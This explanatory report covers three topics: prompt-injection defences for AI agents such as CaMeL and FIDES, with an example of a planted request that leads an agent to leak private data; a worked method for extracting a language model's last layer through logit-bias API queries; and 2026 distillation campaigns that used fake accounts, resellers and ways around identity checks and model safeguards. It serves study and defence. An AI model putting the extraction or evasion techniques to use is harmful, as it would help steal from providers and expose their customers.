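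Meta suggests limiting whose mail an email assistant reads or whom it may write to, running it without real private data, or having a person check each draft. The request about Bob's email involves all three properties, so the rule would require the employee to approve the message. This would work if the employee noticed the wrong address. Meta acknowledges that people may approve warnings blindly, and that the rule does not prevent lesser harms such as false information in an answer.

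The rule is easier to apply than CaMeL but much coarser, because it treats the whole session as exposed once the agent has read one untrusted document. CaMeL tracks individual values, so it can allow a message whose recipient and contents came from trusted sources even if the agent has read hostile mail during the same task.

### The cost in usefulness, and who has adopted the design

A planner that never sees the results of its tool calls must anticipate everything they might contain. An agent often discovers that it needs another step only after reading something, and Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this problem. If Bob's email said that the report needed a correction first, an ordinary agent could make the correction, but CaMeL's program would have no step for it. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested existing defences on more open-ended tasks, some of which require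 the agent to follow helpful instructions it finds while working. Nearly all the defences that had scored almost perfectly on older benchmarks struggled on these tasks.

Supporters of the design expect the drop in task completion to shrink as planners improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks with CaMeL's policies turned off. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Even the smaller drop is large, and turning the policies on would probably increase it.

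Planners can also prepare for more possibilities in advance. The computer-use programs in Foerster and colleagues' study averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved undefended, the protected version solved 62 within five attempts each but only 31, or 28%, on the first. A user who runs a task only once should expect a success rate closer to 28%.

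Garby and colleagues instead let the planner declare in advance that a particular piece of outside data is acceptable, such as a friend's bank details on the friend's own website. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on, twice CaMeL's rate. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both times by replacing a file that told the agent whom to pay. The agent blocked this attack when the researchers withdrew the planner's permission to accept outside data, but it then completed fewer ordinary tasks. Their system also has a machine-checked proof that rules out the kind of tracking errors they found in CaMeL.

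Microsoft has gone furthest in turning the approach into a product. Its researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) designed FIDES, which also labels data by origin and confidentiality but lets the planner choose one step at a time while hiding untrusted results from it. This flexibility can require many more tokens. In Foerster and colleagues' computer-use tests, FIDES added 29.6 times the undefended agent's total token use, while CaMeL added 1.88 times. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents.

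Microsoft has also built prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. In one attack it considers, a stranger posts a request in a public code project, asking the agent to copy information from a private project into the public one. Labels can stop this by keeping private data out of public comments, and Microsoft says its earlier research showed they can also reduce how often a person has to step in. The Frontier Model Forum now lists CaMeL among the controls available to developers, but adoption is at an early stage. In its May announcement, Microsoft wrote that most agents in use still relied on a defensive system prompt or a hand-made list of what to allow.

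## Recovering a model's last layer through its public interface

Separating an agent's decisions from untrusted text protects the data the agent can reach, but not the model itself, which anyone with a paid account can query. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, March 2024) showed that queries alone could recover some of the exact weights of a commercial language model. The attack extracted the whole last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. The last layer is only a small share of a model's weights, and providers have since restricted the API features that made the attack cheap.

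### Solving equations for the weights

The idea dates from 2016, when cloud companies had begun selling access to much simpler models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked several kinds, including logistic regression, which answers yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and turns the total into a probability:

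f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The APIs returned this probability to high precision. Since σ is reversible, an attacker can work back from each probability to the total inside the brackets, which gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's service. They also copied models they had trained themselves on Amazon's service, using 650 queries for one and 1,485 for another, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. Returning only the yes or no did not prevent extraction, but it made it harder, requiring up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model.

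Later researchers extracted deeper neural networks, working upwards from the input layer. They changed an input by a tiny amount and observed how the output changed. Language models are far larger, and because they accept only whole tokens, an attacker can't make such tiny changes. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues started from the output instead.

### Why the answers reveal the last layer

A language model's earlier layers turn the context into a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. The number d is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix W with d columns and one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives every token a score, also called a logit:

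z = W h

A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary size, v, is usually much larger than the width, d. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, v is 32,000 and d is 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores.

Suppose an attacker collects the scores for n different prompts as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q, which is the number of linearly independent columns, cannot be greater than d. With more than d varied prompts, it will almost always equal d.

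Take a toy model with four words and d = 2. The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table:

| Word | Row of W (secret) | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Score, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| ran | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The secret hidden vectors are (1, 2) for prompt A, (3, 1) for B and (5, 0) for C. Each score in column C is twice the score in column B minus the score in column A. The third prompt therefore adds nothing new, and neither would a fourth, so the attacker can conclude that d = 2.

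When Q has thousands of columns, the attacker uses the singular value decomposition. This factors Q as U Σ Vᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how much of Q lies along each direction. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank. In the toy example, the singular values are about 14.2, 3.5 and 0. On a real model, rounding errors keep the later values slightly above zero, so Carlini and colleagues look for the steepest drop. They tested this on six models with public weights, and their estimate was within one of the true width in five cases. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but appeared to have 757, because at the precision they used, its hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions.

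The decomposition also gives the last layer W up to an unknown d-by-d matrix G, because U Σ = W G. In the toy example, the attacker can skip the decomposition and use columns A and B as the stolen layer. Its rows are (1, 3) for "cat", (2, 1) for "dog", (3, 4) for "sat" and (0, 5) for "ran". The relationships between these rows are the same as in the true layer, although the values differ. The row for "sat" is still the sum of the rows for "cat" and "dog", and the row for "ran" is still twice the row for "cat" minus the row for "dog".

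An attacker cannot remove G completely, however many queries they send. A model with last layer W G and hidden vectors G⁻¹h gives exactly the same scores as the original, since (W G)(G⁻¹h) = W h. Carlini and colleagues proved that the earlier layers of a standard language model can always be adjusted to produce G⁻¹h when G is a rotation or reflection, so the model's answers never determine W exactly.

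### Getting the scores from OpenAI

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, rather than the full list of scores. But its logit bias setting let customers add a number to the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to stop a word from appearing.

Adding a large bias B to four tokens pushes them into the top five, next to the token R that the model would normally have preferred. Each log-probability y is a score minus a constant that is the same for every token in that answer. The constant disappears when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another:

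zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each query therefore reveals four scores relative to R. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the attacker needs 25,000 queries to get every score for one prompt, but fewer to find the width, because scores for slightly more than d tokens are enough.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
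|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers also compared the extracted layers of ada and babbage with the real weights, using the G that gave the best fit. The typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on public models. Carlini and colleagues write that the full extraction worked on all five models, but in their results they mark it as not carried out on the last three, to protect the weights.

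OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently described the same weakness and published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty answers would inflate the measurement. They inferred from this that the model probably used about 7 billion weights for each token. The guess may be right, but OpenAI did not always use powers of two, since babbage-002 has a confirmed width of 1,536.

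### What providers changed

According to the attackers' web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the method in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited how customers could use logit bias and log-probabilities together. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

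The attack still works under this restriction, but it takes more queries. An attacker who has logit bias but no log-probabilities can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias required reveals its score. The best version of this method takes 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the method used on OpenAI. Removing logit bias would be safer, but customers use it to block words and control the model's output.

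Finlayson and colleagues did not think providers needed to change anything. They argued that knowing the width would not help a competitor build a better model, and that access to the scores lets customers check what they are paying for. The set of score lists a model can produce works as a signature. If the scores change but the signature does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but worried that someone would extend the attack.

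Providers have mostly chosen to restrict what their interfaces reveal. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) report in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that major models no longer accept the specific queries the attack used.

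Boyle and colleagues propose adding noise to the scores so that providers could safely return them. An attacker can average away fresh random noise by repeating each prompt about 40 times, so their method computes the noise from the hidden vector and a secret key instead. A repeated prompt then always gets the same noise, which averaging can't remove. In their experiments, the best version hid the width from every attack they tried while keeping the model's output quality high.

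### What later attacks have added

Hiding the probabilities may not be enough if an API still reveals how the model ranks tokens. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) replaced each score with the token's rank and applied the same decomposition. On Pythia 70M, a small public model, they found the width and an approximate version of the last layer. This weakens one of the defences Carlini and colleagues suggested, replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, because attackers can ban the model's first choice, then its next, and so on, until they have the whole ranking.

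Limiting the length of the ranking prevents this. Finlayson and colleagues suggest revealing no more than the top d tokens, or 4,096 for a model such as Olmo 3 8B. In 2023, OpenAI's API let customers adjust at most 300 tokens, so a ban list of that length would probably have been safe.

Other researchers have tried to narrow down G using the fact that most models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer. This places all the hidden vectors on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipse with d dimensions. An attacker who finds the exact ellipse can narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, but this takes roughly d²/2 score lists instead of d. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimate that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. For the largest model, the calculation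 itself would take thousands of years, according to a rough extrapolation from small cases. The method did work on a model with one million weights.

APIs that return log-probabilities also reveal smaller details, such as the number format in which a model computes its scores. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out this format from 20 log-probabilities returned by a single API call. They found that OpenAI had moved from a 32-bit format in GPT-4 to a 16-bit one in GPT-4o.

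### Why the attack stops at the last layer

The attack works because the last layer is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. The layers below it also contain non-linear steps, which destroy the pattern the attacker relies on. For example, squaring every score in the toy example turns column C into 25, 0, 25 and 100, which no combination of the squared columns A and B can produce. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach even the second-to-last layer.

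There has been some progress in theory. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a single simplified attention head, a unit that sets how much each token in a language model influences the others, with about d² queries. But the proof assumes the attacker can feed in any numbers, whereas an API accepts only tokens. Real models also use many heads at once, and the paper proves that different weights can then give identical outputs, so an attacker cannot tell from queries which weights are the real ones. A thief who only wanted a working copy would not need the real ones, since any weights with the same outputs would do. The harder problem is finding such weights for a large model, and nobody has published a practical way to do it. *From Models to Services* (2026), a November survey of attacks on hosted models, still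 cites the 2024 attack as the example of recovering a layer from a production model.

The last layer's share of the weights depends on the sizes of the model and its vocabulary. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its last layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. In LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192, the share is only 0.4%. Olmo 3 8B has a larger vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so its last layer makes up about 5%. The last layer alone is not enough to run a model, and a competitor who mainly wants the model's abilities would do better to train another model on its answers.

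### Stealing the whole file

A thief who breaks into the developer's systems can take all the weights at once, with no unknown G, and run the complete model. The standard analysis of this threat is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by RAND, a US research organisation. It defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 3 covers organised cybercriminals and insiders, and level 5 covers the most capable states when the theft is a top priority for them. A summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Many do not involve hacking. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces a list that includes bribery, extortion, placing a job candidate inside the company, and armed break-ins.

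Developers do not publicly state which RAND level they meet, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic uses its own scale. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a standard called ASL-3, which requires it to be "highly protected" against attackers such as criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. The standard does not cover insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state, so it overlaps with RAND's level 3 but falls well short of level 5. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that Anthropic meets even this standard. Part of the dispute is whether the standard covers staff at partner companies who have physical access to the machines. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because the details of the security measures are confidential. Level 5 is still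 mainly a goal, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write down what it would require of a data centre.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise any access to the weights. It also describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are kept. These limits take advantage of the size of the file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to copy it out is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

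8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

A thief could copy the weights overnight at one gigabit per second, but would need just over nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the developer much longer to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected to set bandwidth limits low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to get the weights out undetected, even after compromising most of the company's systems.

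A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, and it does little to protect secrets smaller than the weights. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the five levels to developers' knowledge of how to build and train better models, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation.

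## The 2026 campaigns to copy American models by querying them

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. AI developers do it routinely, mostly with their own models. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude, in most cases through networks of fake accounts. US security agencies made similar accusations against six companies, five of them on Anthropic's list. China's government rejects the accusations. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

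### How distillation works

The developer first chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. Next it removes refusals, duplicates and mistakes. If the answers are code, it can run each one and discard those that fail. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved answers token by token, as pretraining teaches a model to predict web text.

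Chinese researchers have openly described training models on answers from American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

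Distillation originally needed more than the teacher's text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. If the teacher gives token t the probability p(t) and the student gives it q(t), training reduces this sum over the vocabulary:

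L = −Σ p(t) log q(t)

An API customer usually sees only the token the teacher chose, so the student's loss at that position is −log q(t). Because the teacher chooses each token with probability p(t), the average of this loss over many samples approaches L. If the teacher would write "soon" 70% of the time and "quickly" 30%, a thousand answers would show roughly that split. Hiding log-probabilities, which made it harder to recover a model's last layer, therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

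The student model starts with its own weights, often in a network of a different size from the teacher's. Training adjusts these weights until the student's answers resemble the teacher's, without access to the teacher's weights. The student learns mainly the behaviour that the prompts elicit from the teacher. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

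Most distillation is uncontroversial. AI companies distil their large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and many build on models whose developers publish the weights. Fortune (2026) reports that the US company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need to disguise what it was doing. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models' weights private, and their terms restrict customers from using the models' answers to train competing models.

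### What Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, which wanted coding and tool-use skills, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which also wanted computer-use and vision skills. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000. In some of these, it asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could guide the training of its own model. In others, it asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks it wanted for teaching its models to steer away from censored topics.

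In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports the letter's figures of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, reports much larger numbers. The daily averages below are each period's total divided by its length in days.

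| Company and its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces for agent tasks and software engineering |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning traces and answers to its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning traces and answers for users of coding agents |
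| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning traces, cleaning of training data, hacking skills |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | Improved versions of its own users' coding sessions |

The totals alone are misleading because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's June and September figures overlap, so adding them would count some activity twice.

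An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it passed to Claude, which could mean most of them or very few. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected. But a company may not need millions of examples. The Shanghai researchers used 10,750, and Anthropic says, without giving the results, that its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

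Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by comparing internet addresses, payment methods, timing and the data attached to each request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's request data to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

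This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic has not published the logs, so outsiders have to trust its description. Exact counts are also difficult because some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Anthropic has reasons to want people to believe these accusations. It supports US limits on chip exports to China, and its February post presents distillation as a further argument for them. The rivals it accuses also charge less than it does. Fortune puts the price of Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens and that of Claude Fable at $50.

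Other sources support parts of the story. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and get around its access restrictions. Google has also reported attempts to copy its Gemini models, including one that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. OpenAI and Google are interested parties too. The papers that Reuters reviewed are more independent evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, but they don't show that the developers used fake accounts to get those answers.

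### Fake accounts, resellers and purchased transcripts

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Customers there can get it through proxy services known as "transfer stations", which forward requests to Anthropic and hide where they came from. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. In one case from February, a network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones.

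Most customers in this market are not trying to copy a model. Uren lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among them, some of whom pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several users. Some resellers also cheat by charging for a leading model and sending the request to a cheaper one.

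Resellers earn more by saving their customers' conversations and selling them to AI developers. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts it bought this way. A company that buys transcripts doesn't have to query Claude, so Anthropic would see only the original customers. But the buyer risks getting transcripts from a weaker model that a dishonest reseller has labelled as Claude.

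According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect training data. That seems likely, although a reseller could also make money from such a service.

### Customers whose requests went to Claude

Anthropic's September report also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of deceiving their own customers. Moonshot forwarded customers' Kimi requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek picked out customers using its models inside coding agents such as Claude Code and sent some of their requests to Claude.

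This gave the companies realistic tasks to train on, but also sent their customers' private data to a foreign competitor. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working passwords from several major companies. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone working on data from a Russian defence agency, including live credentials for a government database. Another user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to China's army, uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

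Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, but saved their conversations and later replayed them through Claude to produce better training data. Most of this traffic began as Xiaomi's free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that the company offered the trial partly to attract developers whose sessions it could use. The conversations contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users writing in at least a dozen languages.

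Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was passing their requests to someone else, and thinks DeepSeek probably did not tell its own. A customer could hardly have noticed from the answers alone. The office assistant in the earlier example could leak a company's files if its provider secretly did the same, and defences against hostile emails would not prevent it.

### The US agencies' advisory

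The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) with CISA and the FBI on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

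Some details in the agencies' advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. It also includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September, all after the period the advisory gives.

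DeepSeek later released updated versions of V3 and R1, and the agencies may have meant those. This would explain the mention of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the stated period would still be wrong for the three latest models. Just Security reports better evidence about the original R1. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, early enough to be used in training R1.

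The agencies claim that the models Moonshot distilled include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. They also claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The two documents do not obviously agree, though Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from resellers without Anthropic noticing.

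The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data acquired by distillation. The data would probably have been cheap to buy, since a billion tokens of answers cost $50,000 even at Fable's price. The published figure's larger omission is what the American companies spent developing the models that produced the data.

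### How China and the companies replied

China's government had already answered similar charges in July, after US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing. It said Chinese models often appear very soon after American ones, and that some already lead the world. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

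The short gap between releases is weak evidence that a company did not copy a model. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new Claude model, and at Alibaba's peak rate a company could collect 20 million exchanges in a week. The complaint that people apply a double standard when they use the word "distillation" is fairer, but the best-documented American example involves a model whose developer gave its weights away.

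The ministry also rejected the September advisory. It called distillation a neutral technique common throughout the industry and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Neither reply, as published, deals with the fake accounts.

The companies have said less. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters in November, and *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that it had not responded to the Global Times in June either. In Alibaba's defence, the article quotes an expert, Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime too.

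### Whether it is theft

Distillation itself is not illegal, and breaching a company's terms of service is not necessarily theft. US prosecutors could try charges of stealing trade secrets, but Just Security calls it an open question whether a model's answers count as trade secrets when the company sells them to the public. Charges of unauthorised computer access might fit better, because the campaigns used false credentials. Either way, the US could rarely enforce an indictment against someone in China.

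Many people also have little sympathy for the complaint because the companies making it trained on other people's writing without asking. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" after the February post. American AI companies face copyright lawsuits over their use of such writing, and some of their scraping may have broken websites' terms of service. Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts, and that the US government has a security interest whatever those companies did. It raises the concern that the Chinese military will use copied abilities without the original safeguards. That security concern is a reason for government action, but it doesn't settle who owns a model's answers.

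In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects to the term "distillation attack" because it lumps a standard training method together with false identities, broken terms of service and tricks for getting past a model's restrictions. The charge of hypocrisy is a good reply to the claim that Claude's answers belong to Anthropic, but not to complaints about stolen cards and API keys or the secret forwarding of customers' data. Lambert also fears that confusing distillation with these abuses will produce laws that hurt American companies building on Chinese models. According to the Chinese ministry, nearly 200 US startups have asked their government not to cut off access to those models.

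### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic said in February that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

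*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils other companies' models, gives a technical reason for doubt. Developers use distilled answers mostly to give a model a starting point. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check and is rewarded for solving them. The new model makes these attempts itself, on its developer's own chips. The author suspects that Chinese companies prefer distillation to hiring human experts mainly because it is much cheaper, and thinks they could find enough experts at home.

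However, a teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build the simulated tasks its models practise on. Zhipu had Claude write tasks and their tests. So even if the Zyphra essay is right about where the gains come from, some of them may still depend on American models.

People outside the companies can't easily measure how much distillation improves a model. The clearest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American model's answers, and compare the results. None of the public accusations includes such a comparison for a Chinese company's leading model, so the advisory's description of distillation as the "core" of Chinese development goes further than the published evidence supports.

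### Detecting and blocking the campaigns

A single distillation request can look ordinary. One prompt that Anthropic describes asks Claude to act as a data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many honest customers might also want. The request becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send it tens of thousands of times with small changes. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for such patterns, and tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts instead of banning them one at a time.

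Request volume alone is not a reliable way to identify accounts being used to copy a model. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A busy programmer using a coding agent might send almost as many, because the agent sends a new request after every tool call. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

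Anthropic can also require suspicious users to prove who they are, and bans those who fail. Resellers have found ways around these checks. Uren describes intermediaries who make fake identity documents and, if those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people to complete the checks in person. Each check makes an account more expensive, but a reseller can spread that cost over many paying customers.

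The agencies recommend that AI companies share information with each other and watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. An honest customer whom a classifier flags by mistake could then get worse answers without knowing why. The advisory warns that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect in order to detect such measures.

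Blocking has had some success, but it can send distillers to another company's models. Zhipu tried to use Fable to train its models in hacking, and gave up after Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff judged that their safeguards were weaker.

Uren doubts that the US can dismantle the grey market, because so many ordinary customers pay for it and the transcripts are only a by-product. Even if the US succeeded, the effect might not last. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best models with public weights are now strong enough to serve as teachers, which reduces the need for Claude or GPT. According to the blog Interconnected, losing access to American models would probably be a temporary setback that hurt China's independent AI companies more than large firms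 with plenty of their own data. The White House is more hopeful. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Kratsios made that argument in an April memo, in which he promised to share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. A State Department cable, described in TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The US government has been slower to impose penalties. In June it held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. In July US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators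 said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

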